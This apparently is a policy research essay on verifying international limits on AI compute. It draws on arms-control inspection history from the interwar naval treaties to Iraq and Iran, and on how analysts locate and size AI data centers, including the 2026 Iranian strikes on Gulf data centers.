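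They found only one agreement in the dead zone, the Biological Weapons Convention, and it has serious verification problems. The history of satellites suggests that the technology, and not just relations between the states involved, affects whether they reach agreements. Early satellites did only a few jobs and were fairly easy to identify, and the superpowers agreed in 1967 not to put nuclear weapons in orbit. By the 1970s, a spacecraft that could repair a satellite could also destroy one, and armies and businesses depended on satellites. Repeated talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed.

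### Where AI data centers fall

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to be in the dead zone. The difference between military and civilian AI may lie deep inside the software, and so many other systems will use AI that even limited access to its algorithms could reveal how those systems work. Their 29 cases don't test this prediction, because they leave out technologies that, like AI, mainly improve other weapons.

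An AI data center is easier to monitor than the software it runs, because outsiders can often recognize the building. But they can't tell from outside whether its chips are doing civilian or military work, and the operator can switch between the two by loading different software.

Frontier compute is also a mixed case on integration. The largest training clusters are expensive and few, a little like nuclear plants. But the same cluster may also be used for intelligence or military work, and Daley places frontier compute "uneasily" between fixed missiles and biotechnology. A cluster used only to train commercial models would be much safer to open to monitoring.

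How close a data center comes to the dead zone also depends on what inspectors have to check under the agreement. In their chapter in Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe argue that an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency would fail because verification would probably require developers to disclose their algorithms and training data. That is a strong objection to an agreement on what models can do or how developers build them, but a weaker one to a limit on how many chips a company may connect. An inspector checking a limit on the size of training runs wouldn't need to separate military from civilian work, since a purely commercial run could also break the limit. But the inspector would have to measure the run, and the measurements could reveal more than its size.

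Governments can also make military and civilian uses of a technology easier to tell apart. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for space flight and long-range missiles. Both superpowers later moved many missiles into underground silos, mainly to protect them from attack, and this also made them easier to distinguish from space rockets. The chapter proposes that leading AI states and companies form a "cartel" to set standards for military AI, such as special hardware or separate networks. Separate buildings for military and commercial computing would have a similar effect, though the Army's plan goes in the opposite direction. But separation would also show a rival which data centers to attack in a war.

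### Where the model fits AI badly

In the model, the monitor never sees an attempt to arm where there was none, so an honest builder has nothing to fear from inspection. Coe and Vaynman say that a modest rate of false alarms would not change their results much, but that a high rate would make agreements harder to sustain. In the invented example, suppose that inspections reveal no secrets and catch every failed attempt, but that the monitor attacks after every alarm. The agreement then collapses if the chance of a false alarm is more than about 4% per period, because an honest builder expects a mistaken attack sooner or later, which makes honesty less valuable. Some false alarms seem likely, since AI chips do much the same arithmetic for permitted and forbidden work. The monitor could respond to an alarm with a closer inspection instead of an attack, but this would also reveal more to the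 monitor.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, the builder is either armed or not. They expect similar results if arming came in degrees, but states may be unable to say at what point AI capability becomes dangerous. Daley notes that a developer could reach a forbidden capability without a forbidden training run, by using better algorithms or by giving a finished AI model more computing power to work through each answer. A state could then become dangerous while obeying the agreement, and even a perfect inspector would find no violation.

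The model also assumes that a state that succeeds in arming will reveal it, because it wants to bargain with its new strength. But a government with a very capable AI system might prefer to use it secretly, for example to break into a rival's computers. In the model, the certainty of being discovered after success helps deter cheating, so without it inspectors would have to catch more attempts earlier.

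Finally, the two states can divide what they are bargaining over in any proportion, so the monitor can always offer the builder slightly more. Money from AI and access to the best models may be divisible in this way. Lasting military dominance is harder to share, because the laggard could not hold the leader to its promises afterward. A leader that expected such dominance might therefore refuse even an inspection that revealed only whether it was complying.

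## What happened when inspected states feared attack?

In the bargaining model, rivals can limit weapons if each can watch the other from outside, or if inspectors can enter without learning too much. Coe and Vaynman compared this prediction with the history of the great powers between the world wars, the superpowers in the Cold War, and Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. They calculate that the arms races in these settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. The transparency–security trade-off didn't cause all of that spending, since states also armed for reasons that no inspection could have removed.

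It is hard to tell from abroad whether a state that turns inspectors away is protecting its defenses, hiding a violation or giving in to politicians at home. The best evidence comes from records of what officials told one another in private. Historians have such records for Britain, for parts of the Cold War and for Iraq, where American forces captured Saddam Hussein's archives.

### Britain's bare cupboard

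The Washington and London Naval Treaties limited the size, total tonnage and guns of large warships, and held back naval competition until the mid-1930s. They did not provide for inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, where spies and journalists could follow the work. The British Admiralty wrote in 1932 that inspecting the number of ships or the size of their guns was "clearly unnecessary". A navy could have cheated by a few tons, but nobody thought that would matter much.

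The same governments discussed limits on armies and air forces but never agreed on any. A factory that made airliners could soon make bombers, and a country with conscription could quickly call up trained men. Inspectors could have dealt with much of this. Allied officials had closely supervised Germany's disarmament after the First World War, and even the French, who were inclined to be strict with Germany, admitted that it had worked. France wanted similar inspections in any agreement on land or air forces, but Britain refused.

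British officials feared that inspectors would expose their country's military weakness. The Admiralty warned in 1932 that some stocks of war material had fallen to a "dangerously low level", which was tolerable only as long as other countries didn't know. A year later the First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". Ministers worried about an ally as well as possible enemies. Britain had promised in the Locarno Treaty to help defend France against a German attack, and French inspectors would have seen that the promise was worth little. American officials had a more direct military concern, that Japan would learn too much about the defenses of the Philippines.

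This is good evidence of motive, because the ministers were writing for each other and the truth was embarrassing, although an underfunded navy had some reason to dwell on its empty stores. It is weaker evidence that the trade-off alone prevented an agreement. France wanted Germany to remain militarily inferior, and better inspections would not have made Germans any happier with that. Coe and Vaynman checked another explanation, that governments limited ships because they considered them offensive weapons. They found little support for it in the archives, where each government tended to call the weapons it relied on defensive.

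### Three inspections or seven

In 1951 the CIA studied what would happen if the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to count and inspect each other's forces. Coe and Vaynman quote its conclusion that the aims of minimizing American risks and getting the most disclosure from Moscow were "largely contradictory." Frequent, unrestricted inspections would make it harder for the Soviets to hide anything, but would also expose more American secrets. The CIA expected inspectors on both sides to pick up "collateral" information about the economy, the quality of weapons, training and maintenance. The United States would learn more overall because Soviet society was so closed, but the Soviet Union would "gain heavily" in atomic research. The CIA recommended keeping technical specifications out of the inspections, even though this meant learning less about the Soviets.

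The Soviet Union made a similar point publicly in a 1959 disarmament proposal to the United Nations, saying that until disarmament was complete, a state could use what its inspectors learned against the security of the state they had inspected. It evidently did not object to inspection on principle, since in the same year it accepted inspections in Antarctica, where they did not threaten its other military capabilities.

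The closest precedent for the current fear about AI data centers is the talks on banning nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites. In early 1963, as Daley recounts, Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the Americans asked for seven. Soviet officials had argued that mandatory inspections would let foreigners collect information unrelated to tests. A top-secret paper written for the US arms control agency that year concluded that the main Soviet worry was military, because access to Soviet territory "might yield additional target information" for a strike on Soviet nuclear forces. But this was an American reading of Soviet motives, and the paper also gave a second motive, which was that the Soviet leadership disliked having any authority on its soil that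 it didn't control.

Fear of attack doesn't explain the gap between three and seven visits a year very well. A government that could tolerate three was unlikely to lose a war because of four more. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty. Daley treats both numbers as political judgments about how much doubt each government could accept. American opponents of a ban pointed out that a cheat might muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. The technique was real, but its usefulness depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction, and the opponents chose the ones that made cheating look easiest. The two governments eventually banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, but not underground tests, the only kind that needed inspectors.

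Coe and Vaynman think domestic politics matters mostly because of the trade-off. If inspections had been harmless, they argue, the two governments could have accepted as many as the most suspicious politicians wanted. That would have satisfied people who sincerely worried about cheating, but not those who opposed any ban and treated every remaining possibility of evasion as a reason to reject one. Daley's account suggests there were many such opponents.

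The Soviets' regular refusals of inspections also hid how reluctant the Americans were to accept them. US negotiators sometimes proposed inspections that their own government would not have considered safe at home, because they expected the Soviets to refuse and wanted to look more principled. In 1991 the United States had just discovered an enormous Soviet biological weapons program that violated a treaty both countries had signed, yet it still opposed stronger monitoring of that treaty. The historians Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, whom Coe and Vaynman cite, conclude that it did so mainly to protect its own biodefense program.

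### Counting silos from space

In 1964 the United States proposed freezing both superpowers' missiles, bombers and missile defenses at existing levels, with extensive inspections on the ground. The Soviet Union refused the inspections. American officials privately didn't want them either, since inspectors checking warheads "might disclose sensitive U.S. information". Without inspections, the United States couldn't be confident of catching violations, and the proposal failed.

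The superpowers reached a broadly similar agreement, SALT I, in 1972. By then American satellites could photograph the Soviet Union regularly, and Washington dropped its demand for inspections. The negotiators also switched to limiting silos and missile submarines, because satellites could see launchers but could not reliably count missiles.

Coe and Vaynman compare the two negotiations and attribute their different outcomes to better satellites. They acknowledge in a note that the Soviet missile force had also changed. A freeze in 1964 would have locked the Soviet Union into a smaller force, and it spent the following years building many more missiles. Satellites explain why the Americans could trust an agreement without inspections, but the Soviet buildup probably did a lot to make an agreement acceptable to Moscow.

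SALT I limited missile launchers, which satellites could count, but it didn't stop either side from putting more warheads on each missile, and both did. An AI agreement that relied only on counting data centers from space would have a similar gap, since developers could still improve their algorithms.

### Checking a missile without opening its container

The missiles covered by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 were too small and mobile to monitor by satellite, since their launchers could move at night and hide. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States therefore proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections, with almost unlimited access to any site connected with missiles. Soviet negotiators believed the Americans would use this access to study the strengths and weaknesses of weapons the treaty didn't cover.

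American officials gradually realized that the Soviets would get the same access to the United States and might learn about stealth technology, advanced radar and industrial processes. Coe and Vaynman report that critics inside the government called the inspection plan the "Fruit Loops" proposal, because Soviet inspectors could have demanded to see a breakfast cereal factory. The CIA recommended against any on-site inspections.

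The hardest problem was a factory where the Soviet Union made both the SS-20 missile, which the treaty would ban, and the SS-25, which it would allow. The missiles looked alike from outside and had the same first stage. An inspector who opened every container leaving the factory could have identified the banned missiles, but would also have learned a great deal about the permitted ones.

But their second stages had different dimensions. American engineers designed an X-ray device that could measure the second stage inside a closed container as it left the factory, so inspectors could identify the missile without seeing the rest of it. The final treaty combined this check with declarations, satellites and short-notice inspections, and each side let the other permanently monitor the exits of one factory. Both governments understood that some cheating might go undetected. The Soviets kept watching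 the scanner closely, and later complained that it had recorded images a few centimeters larger than the treaty allowed.

The INF Treaty is the best evidence that inspectors can sometimes learn what they need without learning everything else. But the device doesn't fully explain the treaty's success, because Soviet politics had also changed. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, the head of the Soviet general staff, Sergei Akhromeev, objected that foreign inspectors would find the army's divisions in Europe weak and disorganized and "see all that shame". The political leaders overruled him. They had begun to suspect that the generals were more concerned with avoiding embarrassment than with protecting the country. The chief Soviet negotiator once offered to let Americans inside missile factories when Washington was asking only to stand at the gates. Some of these offers were probably bluffs,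 but they would have been a considerable risk for a government still mainly afraid of what inspectors would see.

The scanner also needed only one measurement to distinguish the banned missile from the permitted one. Nobody has found an equally simple measurement for distinguishing banned training runs from permitted ones.

### Iraq: inspectors at the palace gates

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and any missile with a range of more than 150 kilometers. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checked the nuclear program, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), checked the rest. Severe economic sanctions were to last until Iraq complied. Watching from outside would not have been enough, because American intelligence had badly underestimated Iraq's nuclear program before the war. The extent of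 Iraq's biological weapons program came out only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamil, defected in 1995.

American investigators concluded after the 2003 invasion that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction left and had suspended its programs by 1996, although Saddam hoped to revive them once sanctions ended. Yet Iraq repeatedly obstructed inspectors in the late 1990s. Coe and Vaynman explain this with evidence collected by Gregory Koblentz, a scholar of weapons proliferation. The Special Security Office was responsible for both hiding Iraq's weapons programs and protecting Saddam. Inspectors had to see the palaces where he lived because they were big enough to conceal weapons work. Meanwhile, the United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow him. On captured recordings, Saddam and senior officials discuss whether agreeing to the inspectors' latest request would endanger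 the regime. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to sites tied to Saddam's security.

That pattern alone is inconclusive, because a government hiding weapons would also have kept inspectors away from the office in charge of hiding them. American officials interpreted it that way at the time. But the recordings, and the absence of weapons after the invasion, make fear for the regime a much better explanation of the later obstruction.

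### What leaked, and what people only alleged

Saddam had long claimed that the inspectors were spies. In January 1999, *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999) reported that Clinton administration officials admitted receiving intelligence from the inspectors, but called it a byproduct of their work and denied any joint effort to topple Saddam. A day later, *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* (Lippman and Gellman, 1999) cited American and UN officials who said the United States had listened on and off for nearly three years to the coded radio messages of Saddam's innermost security forces, using equipment that inspectors had secretly installed.

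Washington gave UNSCOM's leaders the parts of these messages that concerned weapons and kept other material, according to the Arms Control Association, an American research organization. Officials argued that Iraq alone was to blame, because it had the same institutions guard both the weapons and the regime. This overlap was the central difficulty, since anyone listening for hidden weapons would also hear how Saddam's guards operated.

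A second operation is less certain. In March 1999 *The Washington Post* reported that American technicians had hidden antennas in the equipment that sent pictures from UNSCOM's cameras to its Baghdad headquarters, and had used them to intercept messages between Iraqi commanders. The Arms Control Association's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* distinguishes this from the radio interception, which the administration had confirmed. In CBS News's report on the new allegation, *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*, a White House spokesman acknowledged that the United States had gathered intelligence but would not say whether it had told UNSCOM. RFE/RL's *Iraq* (1999) reported that UNSCOM's head, Richard Butler, had already denied that his team had helped anyone spy.

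Coe and Vaynman cite reports that the CIA used inspection visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Vest and Madsen (1999) charged that Washington had taken over UNSCOM's intelligence work to gather information for future bombing, but noted that press accounts disagreed about which agencies were involved and what they had done. The administration's admissions don't prove these allegations about purpose.

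The inspectors' findings helped with bombing, whether or not anyone had collected them for that purpose. In December 1998, after Butler reported that Iraq was still not cooperating, the inspectors left and American and British forces attacked for four days. Conversino (2005), in *Operation DESERT FOX*, an article in a US Air Force journal, wrote that the planners "benefited from the wealth of information" that UNSCOM had gathered about Iraq's weapons and security apparatus. Conversino was assessing air power and had no stake in the debate about inspections. According to a newspaper analysis, UNSCOM had even recorded where in the weapons plants Iraq kept the equipment that would be hardest to replace under sanctions.

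The attackers hit 97 sites, including 11 in the weapons industry, 18 security facilities and 20 command posts. An honest inspector had to compile an inventory of missile equipment to check that Iraq was obeying the rules, and that inventory became a guide to targets when governments with access to it decided to attack. A registry of AI chips could be used in the same way, even if the people running it never shared anything improperly.

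The attack also ended the inspections. American commanders estimated that it had set back Iraq's missile program by one to two years. But Conversino notes that work on missiles sped up once the inspectors had gone, and Iraq kept them out for almost four years.

### Was Saddam mainly afraid of exposure?

*Sanctions with Inspectors*, a study that also uses the captured recordings, argues instead that Iraq was defiant mainly because Saddam came to believe that nothing he disclosed would get the sanctions lifted. As early as August 1991 he complained to advisers that he had given up his weapons and received "not even a piece of bread". After Kamil defected, Iraqi officials listed the secrets he knew, disclosed them, and steered inspectors to boxes of documents on his chicken farm. The CIA later judged this a genuine attempt to come clean, but Western governments at the time took it as proof of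 how well Iraq had been lying.

American policy gave Saddam good reason to be pessimistic. Secretary of State Madeleine Albright said in 1997 that the United States did not agree with lifting sanctions just because Iraq met its weapons obligations. In October 1998 Congress made overthrowing him official policy. Saddam told his advisers that Iraq could have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without them, and by the end of 1998 he had chosen sanctions without inspectors.

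Much of Iraq's behavior in the first years after the war was simple concealment. Saddam at first ordered scientists to resume enriching uranium. When he gave that up, he had the weapons and records destroyed in secret and declared only what the inspectors already knew. Iraqi workers stripped a centrifuge laboratory, removed the topsoil and built a replica without detectable traces of enriched uranium. Saddam feared that admitting the extent of the old programs would bring more punishment. His personal security had little to do with it. The secret destruction also eliminated the evidence that Iraq later needed to prove it had disarmed.

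*Sanctions with Inspectors* finds that fear for the regime mattered more in the late 1990s, especially from 1998, so it disagrees with Koblentz less than it first appears to. The two motives also reinforced each other, since Iraq had little reason to expose the palaces for a reward that would never come.

In November 2002, with an American invasion looming, Saddam let inspectors back in. Their chief, Hans Blix, remembered an "almost frantic" Iraqi effort to find evidence for them. Saddam's fear of exposure evidently gave way when refusing looked even more dangerous. Admitting the inspectors did not prevent the invasion, and in March 2003 President George W. Bush said privately that American troops would go in even if Saddam left the country. Coe and Vaynman argue that without the trade-off between transparency and security, Iraq would have opened up fully and the war would not have happened.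 It is plausible that Iraq would have opened up fully in the late 1990s, but doubtful that this would have prevented the war, because by then the US government wanted to remove Saddam as well as his weapons.

### Iran's accusation

Iran's 2015 nuclear agreement gave inspectors extensive access to reactors and enrichment plants, but not to the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a bomb. Critics called this exclusion a loophole. In 2019, Coe and Vaynman thought there might have been no agreement without it, because visits to the bases could have given the United States valuable targeting information. When the United States and Israel later bombed Iran, their targets included the kinds of nuclear facilities that Iran had opened to inspectors.

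Iran then kept inspectors away from the bombed sites, refusing them access in June 2026, as AFP reported in the Deccan Chronicle's *Iran Bars UN Nuclear Inspectors From Bombed Nuclear Sites* (2026). Esmail Baghaei, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that no framework existed for such visits and that Iran would not discuss its defense capabilities in any negotiations, according to *Iran Rejects Nuclear Inspections After US-Israeli Strikes* (2026). In November Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organization, accused the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, of passing information to Iran's enemies, Prensa Latina reported in *Iran accuses IAEA of sharing information with its adversaries* (2026).

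Eslami's charge has far less support than the claims of leaks in Iraq, which American officials partly confirmed. He made it when his government was already refusing inspections and needed a justification. The attackers also didn't need a leak to find Iran's main enrichment plants, whose locations had been public for years. Inspectors could in principle have supplied finer details, and Iraq's experience is a reason not to dismiss the idea, but Eslami's accusation doesn't show that they did.

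Grossi has continued to urge Iran to resume inspections and clarify what has happened to its enriched uranium, and he describes communication with Tehran as "broken", according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief pushes Iran for answers on bombed nuclear sites*. But Iran's foreign ministry has said that contacts with the agency will continue, according to the same newspaper's *Iranian IAEA interactions to continue, Iran's Foreign Ministry spokesperson says*.

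Iran has a plausible security reason to refuse inspections of its bombed nuclear sites, even if nobody at the IAEA has ever leaked anything. Inspectors would see what had survived, which an attacker considering another strike would want to know. India and Pakistan exchange lists of their nuclear facilities under a mutual promise not to attack them, but Iran has no such promise from the countries that bombed it.

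Iran has other reasons to resist inspections too. When Grossi said in June 2026 that inspectors would visit the bombed sites, Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, denied it and said inspections would be possible only once sanctions were lifted, according to Haberler's *İran'dan UAEA'nın nükleer tesis denetimi açıklamasına yalanlama* (2026). A government that sets a condition for inspections is at least partly bargaining, and may not regard them as an intolerable danger. Iran may also be hiding uranium. Outsiders can't yet tell how much each motive matters, because they have no Iranian equivalent of Saddam's tapes.

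## How visible and exposed are AI data centers already?

Many of the world's largest AI data centers, like Iran's main enrichment plants, are in publicly known places. The security risk of a disclosure is therefore its marginal exposure, meaning the extra harm a rival could do with the new information. To estimate that, a government has to know what its rival can see on its own.

### How outsiders find a data center

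Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, publishes a free database with estimates of the power, computing capacity and cost of individual large AI data centers. In late November 2026 it covered 99 sites, whose computing equipment could together draw 15.7 gigawatts. With cooling and other overhead, the total was 20.4 gigawatts, almost twice the peak demand of New York City.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its researchers find data centers, starting with news stories, company announcements, social media posts and older databases. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched satellite images of the county, noticed a large area of freshly cleared land, and recognized the buildings because they looked like an Amazon site in Indiana. They came across new Amazon and Microsoft sites while studying a Meta data center in an Ohio business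 park.

Once someone has located a data center, public documents can reveal more about it. American developers typically need local permits for construction, water and air pollution, and many local governments put the documents online. An application may give the address, the owner, the number of planned buildings and even blueprints. Tax agreements and grid operators' announcements of large new customers can provide further details. Companies also volunteer information. The developer Crusoe published details of the power capacity and number of chips at the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which OpenAI uses, and Elon Musk has posted several times about the two Colossus data centers.

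American law leaves gaps, however. Some local governments publish much less than others, and companies change their plans after filing them. SynMax's *How accurate is our data center forecasting* points out that the federal government publishes a monthly report on power plants but has no equivalent for data centers. SynMax has a commercial reason to stress this, since it sells forecasts based on weekly satellite images of 886 data center campuses. The research firm SemiAnalysis also sells a model that uses satellite images, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

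A foreign government could use the free database, buy the commercial products and gather more information with its own satellites and spies. A major power therefore knows at least roughly as much as the public estimates show.

### From photographs to chips

Epoch estimates how many chips a data center has from photographs of its cooling equipment, which is large and outdoors at most modern AI data centers. Because AI chips turn electricity into heat, Epoch uses the equipment's type, size and quantity to estimate how much power the computers inside can use. It divides this by the power needed for each chip and its supporting equipment to get the number of chips. If Epoch doesn't know the type of chip, it infers the type from what the owner was buying shortly before the building opened. Finally, it converts the result into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide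 the same performance.

Each stage can introduce errors. Manufacturers' specifications suggest that the true cooling capacity could be as much as double or half the estimate. Where Epoch could check its power estimates against figures obtained another way, they were closer than that, at 77% to 118% of those figures. But it tuned its method partly on the same reference data, so this comparison somewhat overstates the method's accuracy. Epoch expects its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time. It once misidentified the type of cooling at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

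Several kinds of evidence together are more reliable than one kind alone. For Abilene, Epoch had six estimates of each building's power capacity, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts, and settled on 147.

Satellite images can also show whether a building is operating, but they can't show who is using it. AI companies rent much of their compute from cloud companies, and the arrangements for a particular site are often secret. Some sites also lack the usual outdoor equipment. A standard Amazon building can house tens of thousands of AI chips without obvious cooling units, although Epoch expects this design to become less practical as chips use more power.

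Epoch estimated on December 3, 2026 that its database covered 46% of the world's AI compute (90% confidence interval 30% to 79%), up from about 15% in November 2025. Most of the increase came from more thorough searching, which suggests that many of the missing sites have not been studied yet. Some are probably too obscure to have attracted news coverage, especially those below 100 megawatts.

### A less complete picture of China

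Most of the sites in the database are in the United States, including 15 in Texas, even though Epoch accepts smaller sites abroad to make its coverage more balanced. This is partly because the United States has more large AI data centers and better public records.

Outsiders can learn a lot about a big Chinese site. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) examines a campus in Inner Mongolia that is probably one of China's largest. It identifies four buildings with enough cooling for AI chips and estimates their combined capacity at 286 megawatts. Using estimates of Huawei's chip sales, it calculates that the three buildings in operation held the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

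The top of that range is almost four times the bottom, but it is still less than a tenth of Epoch's late-November estimate of 1,475,000 H100-equivalents for SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. An analyst can therefore be fairly confident that Horinger does not rival the largest American site, but would have to guess whether Huawei had kept to a limit of 100,000 H100-equivalents.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* also traces the campus's history. Workers began clearing the land in October 2023, after an official ceremony, and the first AI building was running by June 2025. In September 2026 a local government announced that another building had completed a filing it needed before opening, and Epoch used this to predict a start in December. So Chinese officials also publicize data centers, though Epoch lists no detailed permits for Horinger like those it often finds in the United States.

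Outsiders know much less about China's total compute and who uses it. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington cannot know how China is using compute without a measure such as requiring suppliers to identify their customers. Future sites may become known only through leaks. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* cites a Bloomberg report, based on unnamed sources, that the site would have a capacity of about one gigawatt and could partly open in late 2027 or early 2028. DeepSeek has not confirmed the report.

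If both countries declared the locations of all their large sites, Washington would therefore probably learn more that isn't already in public records than the other government would. Secret intelligence that each government already has could reduce or reverse this difference.

### Iran's attacks in the Gulf

In late February 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and Iran retaliated across the Middle East. On March 1, drones hit data centers owned by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. Amazon said that two in the United Arab Emirates were "directly struck" and that a strike "in close proximity" had damaged a third in Bahrain, according to AFP's *Drones hit Amazon data centers, facility in Gulf amid US-Israel-Iran war* (2026).

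The strikes damaged the buildings and interrupted their power, and firefighting caused water damage, as Chan reported in *Iran's revenge* (2026). Two of the three groups of data centers in Amazon's Emirati region went offline. The Uptime Institute, which studies data center reliability, considered the strikes the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of Amazon's size, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*. Banks, payment services and delivery apps had outages.

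On March 31 Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) named 18 companies as potential targets. It called American technology and AI companies "the primary element in designing and tracking assassination targets", according to bne IntelliNews' *IRGC threatens to strike US tech companies in retaliation for assassinations*. The list included Microsoft, Google, Meta, Nvidia, Oracle and the Emirati AI company G42, as well as the bank JP Morgan, the carmaker Tesla and the aircraft manufacturer Boeing. It did not include Amazon.

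Amazon's operations in Bahrain nevertheless suffered more damage around April 1, according to a *Financial Times* report based on one unnamed person and cited in *Amazon’s Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say* (Pattanaik, 2026). Bahrain's interior ministry had confirmed a fire at a company's facility after an Iranian attack but did not name the company.

The evidence of a strike on Oracle is weaker. On April 2 the IRGC claimed to have struck an Oracle data center in Dubai and Amazon's in Bahrain, according to bne IntelliNews' *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres* (2026). Dubai's government denied the Oracle strike, according to India TV's *Oracle date centre in Dubai hit or not?*. Two days later the government confirmed that debris from an aerial interception had fallen on the facade of an Oracle building, but called the incident minor and reported no injuries,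 according to The Tribune's *UAE*. Later accounts, including an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, describe a damaged Oracle data center, which is more than Dubai confirmed.

In July, after a ceasefire ended, the IRGC said it had destroyed Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain with cruise missiles. CNBC could not verify the claim (*Iran says it attacked Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain*, 2026).

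The damage lasted much longer than a typical cloud outage. In September Amazon said it could not restore data that customers had stored only in one of its three groups of data centers in the Emirates (Haranas, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, 2026). Its Bahrain region was effectively offline. Most customers had resumed work elsewhere, using backups or data they could still reach.

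These attacks show that a state at war is willing to bomb data centers. They are much weaker evidence that a state would attack one in peacetime to stop a rival's AI project. Iran was already under attack, and there is no public evidence that any of the damaged sites was training a frontier model.

### Would secrecy have protected them?

Amazon was already fairly secretive about its data centers. According to Chan, the company doesn't usually disclose how many it operates, only that they are in 39 regions around the world. Groups of data centers within a region may be up to 100 kilometers apart. Iran still hit two of Amazon's data centers in the United Arab Emirates directly. Mike Chapple, who teaches information technology at the University of Notre Dame, told Chan that data centers are massive and hard to hide.

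Shilov (2026) reported in *Chinese satellite firm used 16 Nvidia A800 GPUs to train military-spotting AI* that a Chinese company had sold Iran a satellite, which Tehran used to target American bases in Saudi Arabia and Jordan. The sale shows that a country can buy surveillance it would struggle to build, though it doesn't show how Iran found Amazon's buildings. The company had trained its AI for spotting military objects on just 16 chips, so searching large numbers of images automatically may not take much compute.

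Secrecy about what the data centers were doing might have mattered more. Kahn (2026) reports in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that, according to Iran's Fars News Agency, Iran deliberately targeted the Bahrain site "to identify the role of these centers" in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. The US military uses AWS, including to run Anthropic's AI model Claude for some intelligence work, and news organizations had reported that the military used Claude during the strikes on Iran. It isn't publicly known whether any military work was running in the damaged buildings.

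If Iran took the connection seriously, hiding Amazon's military contracts might have made the company a less obvious target, and proof that the Bahrain site did only civilian work might also have helped. But Iran had other reasons to attack. The Modern War Institute article argues that the strikes let it punish economically important American companies and the local organizations that depended on them, and threaten more damage if its demands weren't met. A site that ran only banking software would have served those purposes too, so an inspector certifying it as civilian would not have protected it.

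So more secrecy about locations probably wouldn't have prevented the March strikes. The evidence is biased, though, because if Iran wanted to hit another data center and couldn't find it, nobody would have reported an attack there.

### Building data centers abroad

In May 2025, President Donald Trump announced agreements to build frontier AI data centers in Saudi Arabia and the Emirates. Iran later threatened one of the resulting projects, a $30 billion Stargate data center in the Emirates, but did not attack it. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns that such agreements could put some of America's most important strategic assets in a volatile region. It describes data centers as costly to conceal and often physically vulnerable, and says no agreement with a host government can guarantee their safety.

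Building a data center abroad also gives a third government access to information about it. Brookings notes that the host may be legally able to make companies disclose data or change how they operate, and that even close allies' laws and intelligence services don't always serve American interests. A state that tells its main rival nothing about a data center could still have to answer the host's questions. If the host has good relations with the rival, or poor security, the information may spread further. The host can also gain leverage over the United States, since moving a large data center would be slow and expensive.

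Brookings wants governments to decide which kinds of work can go to which countries, and under what conditions. For example, answering customers' questions works better near the customers, while training can happen almost anywhere. Brookings does not conclude that American companies should keep everything at home. The paper is the first in a planned series and doesn't yet estimate how likely the various threats are.

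A country that builds data centers at home depends less on foreign suppliers, but it also gives adversaries buildings to locate and measure. Researchers at the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratory have modeled "AI sovereignty", the extent to which a nation independently controls its AI technologies. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* describes their model, in which two competing countries each try to build up their own compute, power, data and workforce and to degrade the other's. Larger powers have some protection, because attacking data centers inside their borders would be a much more serious act of war than attacking one in a small Gulf state.

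The model maps these relationships without simulating them numerically, and some of its values are assumptions, so readers can't use it to determine how much exposure is worth accepting for more independence. Public estimates also go out of date quickly. The model lists the Abilene site's power as about 295 megawatts, while Epoch's estimate in late November was 824. Most of the difference is probably due to new construction.

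### What a declaration would add

The marginal exposure from a declaration depends heavily on what the state declares.

| Information | What outsiders can often find out | What a declaration could add |
|---|---|---|
| Location of a large site | Address, owner and construction history | Confirmation |
| Location of small or hidden sites | Little, until someone notices them | A complete list |
| Size | Power, fairly closely; compute, less reliably | An exact number of chips |
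| Schedule | When a building starts operating | When an important training run starts and ends |
| Importance | Who owns the site, but often not who uses it | Which sites matter most to the AI program |
| Backup capacity | Little | Whether work could continue elsewhere after a loss |

Confirming the location of a large site that is already in a public database gives attackers almost no new information, but revealing the site's importance could give them more. More than 10,000 data centers operate worldwide, according to the Modern War Institute article, and Epoch's database narrows the list of likely frontier sites to a few dozen or a hundred. Declaring that a particular training run will take place at a particular site could narrow the list to that site.

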